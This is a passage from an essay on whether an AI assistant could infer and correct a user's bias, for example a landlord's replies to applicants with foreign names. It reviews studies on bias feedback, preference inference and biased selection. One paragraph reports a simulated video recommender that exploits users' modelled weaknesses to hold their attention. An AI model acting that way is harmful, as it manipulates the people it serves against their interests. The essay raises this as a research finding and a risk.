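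The teachers in the first experiment learned both that implicit stereotypes exist and that they themselves had one. Alesina and colleagues ran a second experiment online to separate the two. All 179 teachers took an IAT and then received an email about implicit bias in society and how it can harm pupils. For 91 of them, the email also included their own score. About three weeks later, each teacher graded ten short tests, to which the researchers had randomly assigned four immigrant names and six native names.

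On average, adding the personal score did not raise immigrants' grades relative to natives'. But the average hid a difference between teachers. Among those who got only the general message, the estimated advantage for immigrant names was

0.420 − 0.426 × (IAT score)

A teacher with a score of zero gave immigrant names 0.42 points more than native names for work of the same quality. At the average score of 0.70, the advantage was about 0.12 points. Only teachers who scored above roughly 1.0, well into the range classified as strong on the test, gave immigrant names fewer points than native names.

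For a teacher with a score of zero, personal feedback turned the 0.42-point advantage for immigrants into a statistically insignificant disadvantage of 0.16. It also led teachers with strong stereotypes to raise immigrants' grades. Teachers therefore seem to have learned from personal feedback how much to adjust, as Wilson and Brekke's theory requires. The two changes roughly cancelled out in the average. The estimate at zero is partly an extrapolation, though, because four in five of these teachers scored above 0.35.

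Right after the test, the researchers asked the teachers to guess their results, and 81 percent underestimated their own bias. The effect came from this group, which suggests that feedback works by telling people something new. But nearly all the teachers with moderate or strong stereotypes were in this group, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of being surprised from that of having a high score.

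Alesina and colleagues conclude that personal feedback and a general message have similar average effects. The online experiment doesn't quite establish this, because every teacher in it received the general message. It shows that personal feedback added nothing on average, but not that the general message had any effect. The researchers wanted a third group with no message, but couldn't recruit enough teachers during the pandemic.

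Two other studies suggest that general information can work. Devin Pope, Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers reported in 2018 that racial bias among professional basketball referees disappeared after the media publicised an academic study of it. Alesina and colleagues point out that the referees had learned about bias in their profession, not about their own. But the referees had also learned that the public was now watching for it, and they might have changed their calls for fear of criticism even if they believed they had always been fair. Nobody will be watching the man answer his messages, so the other study, by Anne Boring and Arnaud Philippe, is closer to his situation. They told university students about implicit bias while the students were filling in evaluations of their teachers, and this reduced gender discrimination.

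A general message is useful to an assistant because the assistant can give it without evidence about the particular user. It can tell any landlord that people often reply less to those with foreign names. But landlords who were already fair may overcompensate, as the teachers with low scores apparently did.

### When the bias is about oneself

In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Owen and Rury (2026) tested the idea tried with the Italian teachers on people who might hold stereotypes about groups they belonged to. In autumn 2024, they recruited 876 students at a selective public university in the American Midwest. The students were to take an IAT that measured how strongly they associated men with STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and women with the humanities. Half were assigned to see their result, with a message saying that awareness of stereotypes may help people act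 less in line with them. The researchers emailed the message again in November, just before students registered for spring courses. Owen and Rury (2024) had predicted in their trial registration, *Gender-STEM Stereotypes and College Major Choice*, that feedback would narrow the gender gap.

The gap seems to have widened instead. Men assigned to feedback were 8.6 percentage points more likely to take a STEM course in the spring, and took 1.4 more credits. Women, whom the study grouped with non-binary students, were 5.4 points less likely to take one, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The declines were clearer among Black, Hispanic and Native American women (17.6 points), women from families earning less than $100,000 (17 points), and women who had not planned to major in STEM (13.2 points). There was weaker evidence of a 10.6-point decline among women whose mathematics scores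 were below the sample average. Owen and Rury divided the students in many ways and measured several outcomes, so some of these differences may be flukes, though most are in the same direction.

The content of the feedback made no clear difference. Women who learned that they associated STEM with men responded much like those who learned that they associated it with women, or with neither. In the online experiment with teachers, by contrast, the response depended on the score. For the students, the mere mention of a stereotype may have mattered more than its content. Owen and Rury suggest that the cause may be stereotype threat, in which people who fear confirming a stereotype about their group do worse or withdraw. On this account, a woman who already doubts that she belongs in a physics class would doubt it more after reading twice about the association between physics and men.

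The men's results are another case in which the three targets did not change together. Feedback lowered men's scores on a second IAT by about a third of a standard deviation, so their association between men and STEM seemed to weaken, but they also signed up for more STEM courses. Only 287 students took both tests, and the men who took the second one changed their courses less than the others did. Still, anyone looking only at the test scores would have thought the feedback was working as intended.

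An earlier experiment shows more clearly that correcting a mistaken belief may not change a decision. In a study of 5,700 students in seven introductory STEM courses, *College Major Choice and Beliefs about Relative Performance*, Owen (2022) told students how their results compared with their classmates'. The information substantially reduced the gender gap in mistaken beliefs about performance but hardly changed course choices.

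But a third feedback experiment had the result Owen and Rury had hoped for. In *Stereotypes, Awareness, and STEM Major Choice*, De Paola, Ordine and Rose (2025) studied 566 pupils in their last year of school in Calabria, a region of southern Italy with traditional views on gender. Women with strong stereotypes who learned their scores became more likely to enrol in STEM at university, while men with strong stereotypes became somewhat less likely. Owen and Rury point out that the main analysis covered only 252 people and relied on what those people later said they had chosen. They add that the positive effect for women weakened in some versions of the analysis, and that feedback seemed to discourage women with little or no stereotype.

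| Study | Whom the decision affects | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alesina and colleagues, in schools | Pupils | Feedback after grading | Gap narrowed by 0.35 points |
| Alesina and colleagues, online | Pupils | General message only | No average difference; strongly biased teachers graded immigrants higher |
| Owen and Rury | The student | Test without feedback | Men took more STEM; some groups of women took less |
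| De Paola and colleagues | The student | Email without a score | Women with strong stereotypes moved towards STEM |

### Why the results differ

Owen and Rury think the key difference is that their students held a stereotype about their own group, while the teachers held one about other people. There is good reason to expect this to matter. A teacher who learns that she may be unfair to immigrants can look again at an immigrant pupil with a 5.5 and perhaps round up the grade. A student who learns that she associates science with men has no such obvious response. She might take chemistry to defy the stereotype, or decide that the test explains why she never felt at home in the laboratory and drop the subject.

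The two studies also differ in what counts as success. Pupils who do the same work should get the same grade, so a gap between their grades is an error a teacher can try to correct. But there is no correct number of science courses for a given student. The message asked students to make a more objective decision about their own path, and a woman who then chose history may have done that. Owen and Rury can show that feedback changed choices in a direction they didn't want, but they can't show that the students chose badly.

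The decisions also differed in effort and risk. Rounding up a grade takes a second, while a STEM course takes a semester and can lower a student's average. Feedback may change small, close decisions more easily than large ones, regardless of who the bias is about. The landlord's replies are small, close decisions.

But the distinction between oneself and others can't explain everything, because the pupils in Calabria also held stereotypes about themselves, and many of the women moved towards science. They were younger, lived in a more traditional place and were choosing a whole degree rather than next semester's courses. Both groups in that study were also advised to follow their real interests, which may have softened the message. None of these experiments gave the same people feedback about both a bias towards others and a bias concerning themselves, which would be needed to test the explanation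 properly. It remains a plausible guess, and a reason for more caution when the user is also the person the bias may hurt.

Suppose an assistant that filters job adverts notices that a woman skips engineering jobs she is well qualified for. If it tells her that she seems to avoid jobs people associate with men, she might apply for more of them, or she might take it as a reminder that she would be the only woman on the team. The assistant could instead tell her that her experience matches six of a job's eight requirements, which gives her a reason to look again without bringing up the stereotype.

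### A system that teaches fairer decisions

The feedback in these experiments was about an IAT, but an assistant would have evidence about the person's actual decisions. Yang and colleagues built a system that gives feedback on such decisions and tested it on 99 people prone to bias, who judged other people's incomes or likelihood of repaying a loan.

The system, which they call fair machine guidance, first has a user judge a set of people. From these judgements it estimates a statistical model of how much weight the user gives to each attribute, such as occupation or education. It then builds a second model from the same judgements, but with a constraint called demographic parity: the share of people who get a favourable judgement must be the same in both groups. With 1 for a favourable judgement and z for the group, the condition is

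Pr(judgement = 1 | z = 1) = Pr(judgement = 1 | z = 0)

The system shows the user both models in a chart, along with selected cases in which the fairer model would have judged differently. For each case, it gives the fairer judgement. The aim is for people to judge more fairly later, without the system's help.

The comparison group received only a plain summary of their own bias, such as the percentages of men and women they had rated as high-risk. The elaborate guidance reduced bias no more than this summary did, but it changed how people thought about the task. They became less confident that their judgements were fair, and many realised that they had relied on only part of the information. Several doubted that the system was fair, and most considered its advice before deciding whether to follow it.

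An assistant could show the landlord almost the same plain summary, telling him that he answered 50 percent of applicants with local names and 33 percent of those with foreign ones. The study suggests that a more elaborate lesson may not improve his replies further. It is weaker evidence that the percentages help, because everyone received either the percentages or the guidance. People whose first judgements were very uneven may also look less biased the second time merely because their first round was more uneven than usual for them.

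Demographic parity is a debatable goal to teach. If fewer of the applicants with foreign names can move in on the right date, then to equalise his reply rates the man would have to ignore the date for some of them. Participants who doubted the system's fairness may have had a similar objection.

### What to expect from reporting a pattern

If the assistant tells the man about his replies, his situation will resemble the teachers' more than the students'. The bias concerns other people, the remedy is easy to see, and each reply takes him little effort. He also says that names don't matter to him, and the teachers who professed equal treatment were the ones who responded most. It is reasonable to expect a report to change some of his replies. How many is unknown, because no study here told people about their past treatment of real applicants and then followed what they did next.

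The report should reach the landlord when he is about to answer messages. The teachers received their scores shortly before grading, and the students in Boring and Philippe's study read about bias while filling in the evaluations. A report that arrives in August will have little effect on how he lets a room in November. But good timing doesn't guarantee a good result, as Owen and Rury's reminder before course registration showed.

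The report should give the size of the gap as well as its direction. A landlord who reads only that he is "biased against foreign names" may correct too little or too much. Telling him that an even rate would have meant about five more replies out of 30 shows him roughly how much to change. The assistant could also report when it finds no gap. Landlords who answer evenly but have heard a lot about discrimination might otherwise start favouring foreign names, as the low-scoring teachers seem to have done before they saw their scores.

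Even an assistant that only reports a pattern could do real harm if it is wrong, because a conscientious person will act on the report. Suppose the landlord's applicants with foreign names had mostly written after he had already found a tenant. He believes the report, feels ashamed and starts inviting people to viewings whom he would reasonably have turned down. The teachers changed their grades because of a test whose results were barely consistent, so people evidently act on weak evidence.

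### Changing the decision instead

The poor record of training doesn't show that trying to correct biased decisions is hopeless. Training is supposed to change the person, who then makes better decisions, and it can fail at either step. A change to the decision procedure doesn't require the person to change. For example, a spelling checker fixes "necessary" for the many people who never learn to spell it, however often a teacher explains it.

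Lai draws a similar conclusion from the meta-analysis. According to Washington University in St. Louis, he recommends making decisions less subjective, for instance by committing to a job's requirements in advance, as Project Implicit also advises. Similarly, someone who wants to eat fewer biscuits can stop keeping them in the house without having to stop liking them.

Several experiments that Yang and colleagues describe changed the interface people used to make decisions. In a simulated hiring task, bias against African Americans fell when the interface gave more information about candidates or offered fewer of them to choose from. On a mock dating site, people who said they had no racial bias still made biased choices, but the bias fell significantly when they saw the profile text first. These changes didn't teach people anything that would help them on another site, but that matters less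 to the man's applicants than whether they get a reply this week.

The assistant could make similar changes, such as showing the moving date and the message before the name, or go further and adjust the ranking. Training would have left every choice with the man, so its failure makes these options more attractive, but it doesn't show that they would work. Unlike a spelling checker, which has a dictionary, the assistant has no list of the replies he ought to have sent, so it has to work out which of his past choices were due to bias and which to something he cares about.

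## Inferring a bias from a person's choices

Several combinations of preferences and biases can usually explain the man's past replies, and different combinations can call for opposite corrections.

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, combine the two parts in one formula. Let u be the value of an item, such as a post or a film, to the person choosing. Let g be 1 if the item comes from someone outside the person's own group and 0 otherwise, and let b be the strength of the bias. The probability of choosing the item is

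Pr(choice) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − bg)))

The larger u(1 − bg) is, the more likely the person is to make the choice. The probability is 50 percent when u(1 − bg) is 0, 82 percent when it is 1.5 and 88 percent when it is 2.

Suppose a message from an applicant with a foreign name is worth 2 to a landlord, but his bias is 0.25. Then u(1 − bg) is 2 × 0.75, or 1.5, and he answers 82 percent of such messages. A landlord with no bias who values the same message at 1.5 also answers 82 percent. A correction might help the first landlord, but it would override the second one's preference. With ten thousand more such messages, an AI could estimate the reply rate more precisely, but it still couldn't tell which landlord wrote the replies.

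The first landlord answers 88 percent of otherwise identical messages with local names, but the second may do the same if he would rather live with someone local. The comparison reveals a bias only if the assistant assumes that a name makes no difference to what a message is worth to the landlord, which is the point in dispute.

The formula is also odd in that b lowers the probability of a reply only when u is positive. If u is −2, a bias of 0.25 raises the probability from 12 to 18 percent. This matters because people turn down most of what they see. In Agan and colleagues' experiments, participants chose fewer than one film in five, so the typical film had a negative value on this scale. If a typical message with a local name has a value of 0, which gives the man's 50 percent reply rate, no value of b could lower his rate for foreign names. Subtracting the bias, so that the probability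 depends on u − bg, fixes this, but his reply rate still doesn't show whether the cause is bias or a low value. A bias of 0.69 lowers the rate from a half to a third, and so does a value of −0.69 with no bias.

### What unlimited data could not settle

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that works backwards from behaviour to goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what it can achieve when nobody knows how rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions and contains all the person's biases. The result is a policy π, meaning what the person does in every situation:

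p(R) = π

Suppose the observer knows a person's policy π perfectly, so that further observation could teach it nothing. Even then, whatever the policy and whatever the reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce π. The five explanations below of the man's replies all predict exactly the same behaviour.

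| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| A reliable flatmate, whatever the name | Sensibly, apart from a bias against foreign names |
| To send exactly the replies he sends | Perfectly |
| The opposite of every reply he sends | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | Mechanically |
| An unreliable flatmate | By reversing all his wishes, then choosing as in the first row |

Most people would dismiss the last three at once, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that reproduces the man's behaviour must contain the information in that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a plain description of what he does. The second, third and fourth explanations add only a few lines to that description. The last is about as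 simple as the first, since it only reverses two signs.

The first explanation, by contrast, has to specify how strong his bias is in every kind of situation. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods. A full account of that bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and specify whether anyone can measure it in one person rather than a sample. They conjecture, with supporting arguments, that sensible explanations are considerably longer than absurd ones. They prove their claims about the absurd explanations, given a reasonable programming language.

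A forum post about the result, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares it to two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data will ever favour either theory, but this is harmless because anyone can use either one to make predictions. For the assistant, the difference matters, because it should reproduce the man's replies if he wants to send exactly those replies, but perhaps not if he has a bias he would reject. Both explanations predict the same next reply, so checking the assistant's predictions can't help it decide.

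More varied data solves a different problem, which is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour even when people choose rationally. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this problem and notes that observing people in additional environments can narrow the possibilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple example, in which an analyst sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. These rewards always fit the behaviour perfectly, whatever the person values. According to the same paper, observing someone in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover the true rewards, up to a constant, but this assumes that the person chooses in a particular, nearly rational way. The man would be wary in every environment, so the analyst would record his wariness as one of his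 values.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also shows how much depends on such assumptions. An observer who knows only that someone is learning to choose well can work out which action they prefer in each situation, but not how they rank the others. A good model of people's mistakes would help, although someone has to supply it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes earlier research in which modelling irrationality improved estimates of what people want.

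Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a normative assumption, meaning a belief about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone can't provide. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge that a friend has made a mistake, and they must share many of these assumptions, because their judgements often agree. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example of an instruction to remove a person's "unconscious prejudices and fears". An assistant that corrects for the man's bias is following an instruction of this kind, which it can't have learned from his inbox alone.

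### When people learn from biased impressions

A bias can distort what people learn from their choices as well as the choices themselves. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly picks one of several options, sees whether it succeeds, and gradually favours those that seem to do best. Option k succeeds with probability μ_k. A biased user recognises a success with probability s, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability f. To this user, option k therefore seems to succeed with probability

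ν_k = sμ_k + f(1 − μ_k)

Suppose an unbiased user lives in a different world, where the options actually succeed with the probabilities ν_k. If this user and the biased one start with the same beliefs and follow the same learning rule, they are equally likely to produce any given sequence of choices, of any length. An observer who sees only the choices can therefore do no better than chance at telling which user made them. The proof proceeds one choice at a time. After each choice, the two users are equally likely to have any given history of apparent successes and failures, so they are equally likely to hold any given beliefs and to make any given next choice.

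For example, Biechy and colleagues simulated a biased user with s = 0.75 and f = 0.15, choosing among four options with success rates of 20, 50, 60 and 35 percent. To this user, the rates seemed to be 27, 45, 51 and 36 percent. An unbiased user whose options really had those perceived rates behaved the same way, and programs trained to tell such users apart were right about half the time.

The proof still works if the distortion differs between options, which is closer to the man's situation. Suppose 60 percent of his viewings go well, whoever comes. He recognises a good viewing every time with local applicants but only 80 percent of the time with foreign ones, and he never mistakes a bad viewing for a good one. So 48 percent of viewings with foreign applicants seem to him to go well. His invitations would look just like those of a fair landlord whose viewings with foreign applicants really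 did go well 48 percent of the time.

The theorem applies only when the observer can't see the outcomes. In the simulations, an observer who could see them gradually learned which user was biased. An assistant could compare the man's choices with their outcomes if it knew which of his past tenants paid on time and stayed as long as they had promised.

Confirmation bias is a separate case because the distortion grows with the user's confidence. Someone who expects an option to do well tends to see its failures as successes, which makes them more confident. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a user may stay with an inferior option forever. In one simulation of 1,000 rounds, biased users' shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option, was 17 times that of unbiased users. It is still unknown whether an observer could detect this bias just by watching.

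An observer that can intervene can expose confirmation bias by waiting until the user is confident about an option and then making that option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on the option, while one with a strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In simulations, the observer could tell the two apart with 95 percent accuracy after 16 rounds if it could also force the user to choose the option, and after 27 rounds if it had to wait for the user to do so.

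This test can fail for a fixed bias like the one in the theorem. If a biased user never mistakes a failure for a success (f = 0), they see an arranged failure just as an unbiased user would, so their behaviour still doesn't reveal whether they are biased. The assistant would also have to arrange the failures, ruining some 16 viewings in a row to find out whether the man is too loyal to local applicants. Biechy and colleagues consider even this number far too disruptive for real use and would prohibit made-up outcomes altogether. They also tested the method on simulated users rather than people, whose choices may change because they are tired or annoyed.

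### Comparing hurried and considered choices

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) use the term "inversion problems" for tasks in which an algorithm predicts behaviour but its designers want to know a mental state behind it. They imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner keeps a few small bags of Doritos as a compromise with himself, because he eats whatever is there. The pantry correctly predicts that he will eat more and orders larger bags. Better predictions would make this worse. They compare the problem to sonar, where working out distances from echo times requires a physical model of how sound travels through water. Inferring what people want from what they do likewise requires a psychological model.

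One practical way to infer a bias is to compare a person's more automatic behaviour with their less automatic behaviour. If stereotypes influence quick choices more than slow ones, a preference for one's own group that shrinks when people have more time to choose may be partly a bias. An assistant could make this comparison without deliberately causing anything to fail.

Agan and colleagues tested the idea with films. Participants chose four films from a set of recommendations, knowing that they would receive a link to watch one of them. Each recommendation carried a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender, so the names were unrelated to the films' quality. The researchers told half the participants that they had only five minutes and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the rest that they had 15 minutes, which was plenty. The first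 experiment had 981 participants. The second had 753, all white men, which made it easier to define their own group.

The researchers then trained two algorithms to rank films by how likely people were to choose them, one on the rushed choices and the other on the unhurried ones. They tested both on the same people, whose choices they had left out of the training. The table shows how much of an advantage films had when someone from the participant's own group recommended them.

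| | Rushed | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, choices | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Experiment 1, algorithm's ranking | 2.7 places | 1.0 places |
| Experiment 2, choices | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Experiment 2, algorithm's ranking | 3.3 places | 1.9 places |

In the first experiment, people chose about 18 percent of the films that members of other groups recommended, so an advantage of 3.1 percentage points is considerable. (The paper's regression gives slightly different advantages, 3.0 and 0.9 points.) The second experiment found no significant advantage in either condition, and the advantage was slightly smaller when people were rushed. A rough average that gives more weight to the more precise experiment suggests that rushing people adds 1.1 points to the advantage, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Together, the experiments are weaker evidence that hurry increases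 this bias than the first is alone.

In the second experiment, the algorithm trained on rushed choices favoured own-group films more, which is puzzling because the rushed participants did not. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many people, which removes noise, and that a small difference in predicted choices can move a film several places in the ranking. This could explain why a bias that is hard to see in the choices shows up in a ranking, but not why the order of the two conditions reversed. The algorithm may have amplified a quirk of the choices it learned from. Testing it on new people shows how it ranks films for them, but not whether an algorithm trained on new rushed choices would do the same.

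### Two Facebook algorithms

The comparison that Morewedge and colleagues cite comes from the same research, in which Agan and colleagues examined two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 Americans, users reported giving more thought to adding a friend than to reacting to a post. If hurried choices are more biased, News Feed should show more bias than People You May Know.

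In the American audit, 662 users shared their screens on a video call. An interviewer recorded the apparent race of the people behind the first 60 posts, and users rated how much they wanted to see each of these people's posts. Among posts with the same rating, those from the user's own race appeared 1.2 places higher on average. For 436 of the users, the interviewer also recorded the first 60 friend suggestions, and the researchers detected no own-race advantage there. They repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. Posts from the user's own religious group appeared 1.1 places higher. The difference for friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, but the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of 0.8 places.

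These results fit the theory, but the two algorithms differ in other ways besides how carefully people make the choices behind them. One ranks posts from people the user already knows, while the other mostly ranks people the user has yet to add. Outsiders also don't know exactly what data either one uses. Users may write to some friends more often than to others, which a rating of a single post would not capture. Agan and colleagues checked one such explanation, that Facebook favours relatives, and found that the advantage remained among posts from non-relatives.

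The questions also differed between the audits. For friend suggestions, users rated how familiar each person was, rather than how much they wanted to see the suggestion. This hardly affects the main comparison, because the raw positions in the American data show the same contrast, with an advantage of 1.2 places for posts and almost none for suggestions. But it matters when judging whether the users' ratings were honest.

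### Whether the slower choice is the truer one

Agan and colleagues call considered choices "preferences" for convenience, though they acknowledge that nobody can be certain of a person's true preferences. The bias we infer depends heavily on that label. Suppose the man answers 73 percent of a certain kind of message from foreign-named applicants when he is hurried and 82 percent when he is not. In the first version of the formula, u(1 − b) is then 1 when he is hurried and 1.5 when he is not. The table shows four explanations that fit both figures.

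| Value of the message (u) | Bias when hurried | Bias when unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Treating the slower choice as the true one means choosing the row with u = 1.5. But time may have removed only part of the bias, as in the two rows below. Kleinberg and colleagues say that a behaviour less prone to bias is still not an unbiased one. To estimate what the man would do with no bias, the assistant would have to extend the trend beyond anything it has observed, and it would need a model to predict whether the trend continues, flattens or steepens. Agan and colleagues propose adjusting rankings by the difference between a more automatic behaviour and a less automatic one. Their method also requires knowing the size of the bias in at least one of the two behaviours, or assuming that one of them has none.

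In the row with u = 1, the hurried choice reflects the man's true preference. He is not very interested in these messages, but when he has time to think, he answers more of them because he wants to look fair, perhaps to himself. A negative bias represents this extra generosity. This explanation is especially plausible if he knows the assistant is keeping a record.

The same doubt applies to the ratings in the Facebook audits. Users said they were about equally interested in posts from their own group and from others, but they may have given the socially desirable answer because an interviewer could see their screen. Agan and colleagues reply that the users did not know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 people they asked had guessed. They add that someone hiding a preference would need to keep a tally across as many as 60 posts. These are good reasons to doubt deliberate concealment,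 but a user could rate posts from every friend in another group slightly higher without keeping a tally.

They also argue, less convincingly, that if users were hiding their preferences, the friend suggestions should have shown a similar pattern, but the suggestions did not. Users rated familiarity for friend suggestions and interest for posts, and admitting that you don't know someone is less embarrassing than admitting that you don't want to see a Black friend's post. Honest answers about familiarity would therefore not show that the answers about interest were honest.

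Another possibility is that hurried people rely on names because they have less other information. Agan and colleagues argue that if the recommender's name helped people predict whether they would like a film, it would have mattered in both conditions. But someone with 15 minutes can read the reviews, while someone with five may reasonably guess that a person like them has similar taste. The guess was useless in this experiment because the names were assigned at random, but participants didn't know that. Similarly, the man might use names to guess who speaks his first language when it's late at night, but find out by reading the messages on Sunday. The gap would then shrink on Sunday even though he wanted the same thing on both days.

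Some choices suggest two conflicting preferences without any comparison of speed. Cunningham and de Quidt, in *Implicit Preferences*, imagine a hiring manager who always picks a woman over an equally qualified man, but always picks the man if their qualifications differ. Suppose each candidate has one of two qualifications, A or B. The manager picks a woman with A over a man with A, that man over a woman with B, that woman over a man with B, and that man over the first woman. No single ranking of the candidates could produce these choices, because they form a circle. They suggest that the manager explicitly favours women and implicitly favours men, because the preference for men appears only when a difference in qualifications obscures it.

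The man's assistant could look for a similar pattern by checking whether names matter more when two messages also differ in other ways, such as length or moving date. But Cunningham and de Quidt show that such a pattern can arise from implicit associations, rule-following, or a wish to send a favourable signal about oneself. A landlord who knows he avoids foreign names and wants to hide it could make the same choices as one who is unaware that he does.

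### What an assistant would need from one user

The assistant has to establish that the man has a tendency before asking whether it is a bias or a preference. Suppose he replied to 30 of 60 past applicants who had local names and 10 of 30 who had foreign ones. The gap is 17 percentage points, but with so few messages the 95 percent range for the true gap runs from 38 points in favour of local names to 4 points in favour of foreign ones. The assistant would need about 136 messages from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

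Comparing hurried replies with considered ones takes far more messages. Even if the gap disappeared whenever he had time, the assistant would need about 275 messages in each of four groups (local and foreign, hurried and unhurried), or 1,100 in all. Most people let a room too rarely to produce that many. The method is more likely to work for decisions about email or news, which people make much more often.

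Carefully designed experiments face the same difficulty. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2020) studies how to detect discrimination by individual employers by sending them fictitious job applications. It estimates that 17 percent of employers discriminate by race. Sending 10 applications to each job would catch only 7 to 10 percent of the jobs where this happens, though it would wrongly accuse fewer than 0.2 percent of the others. An investigator who only needs to catch a few clear cases can accept this, but an assistant has to decide what to do for every user.

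The assistant could supplement the man's record with what it knows about other landlords. Suppose the figure for employers also holds for landlords, so that 17 percent answer half of local applicants and a third of foreign ones, while the rest answer half of both. His 10 replies out of 30 would then raise the probability that he belongs to the first group from 17 to about 53 percent. This is a reasonable use of limited evidence, but the result is still close to even odds, and much of it comes from an assumption about other landlords.

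More messages would not fix the problem of omitted reasons. Suppose the man answers 60 percent of messages that arrive before he has a good candidate and 10 percent of those that arrive later, regardless of the applicant's name. If 48 of the 60 local applicants wrote early but only 14 of the 30 foreign ones did, he would on average answer 30 local applicants and 10 foreign ones, the same figures as before. The assistant can check this explanation because it has the dates, but it can't check reasons that don't appear in the inbox, such as a phone call or a friend's recommendation.

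Adjusting for every available reason can also hide a real bias. If the assistant knows which applicants the man described as "too vague", it might compare only applicants whom he found equally clear. But he may have found some messages vague because the applicants had foreign names, and the adjustment would then hide that bias. The assistant should adjust for facts, such as dates and the length of the stay, and be wary of adjusting for his impressions.

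His beliefs are among the hardest reasons for his choices to observe. Economists usually distinguish discrimination that comes from dislike of a group from discrimination that comes from accurate beliefs about it. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) point out that beliefs can also be wrong, and found that fewer than 7 percent of the empirical papers they reviewed took this into account. Suppose the man treats foreign applicants as though they would stay four months less than they really would. He may dislike the idea of living with them enough to give up four months' stay to avoid it, he may wrongly expect them to leave four months sooner than they would, or each may explain half of the gap. Bohren and colleagues call the combinations of preferences and beliefs that produce the same discrimination an isodiscrimination curve. The replies alone can't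 show where he is on the curve, but the remedy depends on it, because a mistaken belief calls for information rather than a secret adjustment.

Sinha, Asija and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Detection of Cognitive Biases in Actions of Users from Their Logs*, tried to detect biases in individual users by studying about 1,050 marketing analysts on a data platform. They looked for anchoring, which they defined as relying too much on what one did in early visits, and recency bias, defined as relying too much on recent ones. Only 244 analysts had a suitable number of visits, between 10 and 82. The others helped to establish a norm for each task, and the method treated consistent departures from the norm as signs of bias. The researchers had to assume this, because they had no independent record of who was biased. An analyst who keeps to an early routine may simply have found one that works.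 The researchers chose professional tasks because these are supposed to leave no room for personal taste. Taste matters a great deal in choosing a flatmate, so a landlord who chooses differently from other landlords need not be making a mistake.

The assistant therefore needs evidence other than the choices themselves. People using search engines, for example, click more on results near the top of the page, even when better ones appear below. Kleinberg and colleagues describe how researchers measured this effect by tracking people's eyes, which allowed them to improve rankings without knowing everything about what users wanted. In the man's case, the assistant could use records of how past tenancies turned out. If tenants with foreign names were as reliable as the others, it could rule out that he has learned from accurate experience to avoid them. It would have to account for how he chose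 these tenants, since he may have held those with foreign names to a higher standard.

Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest surveying a few users about what they want and applying the results to similar users. A pantry company might learn that 50-year-olds regret eating a lot of Doritos while young athletes mostly don't. This could improve the average user's pantry, but it can't establish that a particular 50-year-old has regrets. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that such inferences will be imperfect, and propose something like a margin of error for mental states. For the replies in the last table, the margin would run from u = 1 to u = 3, and the assistant could narrow it only by asking him or by making an assumption.

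Gorman and Armstrong argue that AI systems should learn people's values directly rather than infer them from a model of people's biases, partly because a system that models someone's weaknesses can exploit them. They simulated a video recommender designed to get users to finish videos. A version that modeled both the users' tastes and their weaknesses succeeded about 77 percent of the time, but left users worse off than if they had done something else. A version that always chose the video the user would like best succeeded only 46 percent of the time, but left users better off. This result follows largely from their assumption that giving in to a weakness has no value for users, but the risk is realistic for a company that earns money from attention.

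*Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that algorithms act as "thought partners" that help people reach their most considered judgement. If the man told an assistant in that role to disregard names, it would not have to deduce his values from his replies. He would have supplied the normative assumption himself, and the assistant would only have to find out whether names affect whom he answers. With his agreement, it could hide the names on a random selection of messages and compare his reply rates with and without names. This test may take several lettings. If 100 of the 200 new messages came from applicants with foreign names and the assistant hid the names on 50 of those, it would have about a 40 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in his past replies.

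## What happens when a system adjusts the result

The assistant has to put this week's messages in some order, even if it never finds out whether the man is biased. The fourth premise is that an adjusted order leads to a better result than an unadjusted one. Whether this is true depends on how likely and how large the bias is, and on what he does with the list.

### A model of biased selection

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, modelled a committee that chooses finalists from two groups of applicants. The committee judges one group correctly and undervalues everyone in the other by the same proportion. They used the model to study the Rooney Rule, which requires at least one finalist from the undervalued group. America's National Football League adopted the rule for head coaches in 2002, and many companies have copied it. Kleinberg and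 Raghavan asked whether the rule, which people often defend as fair to candidates, also gives the committee better finalists by its own standard.

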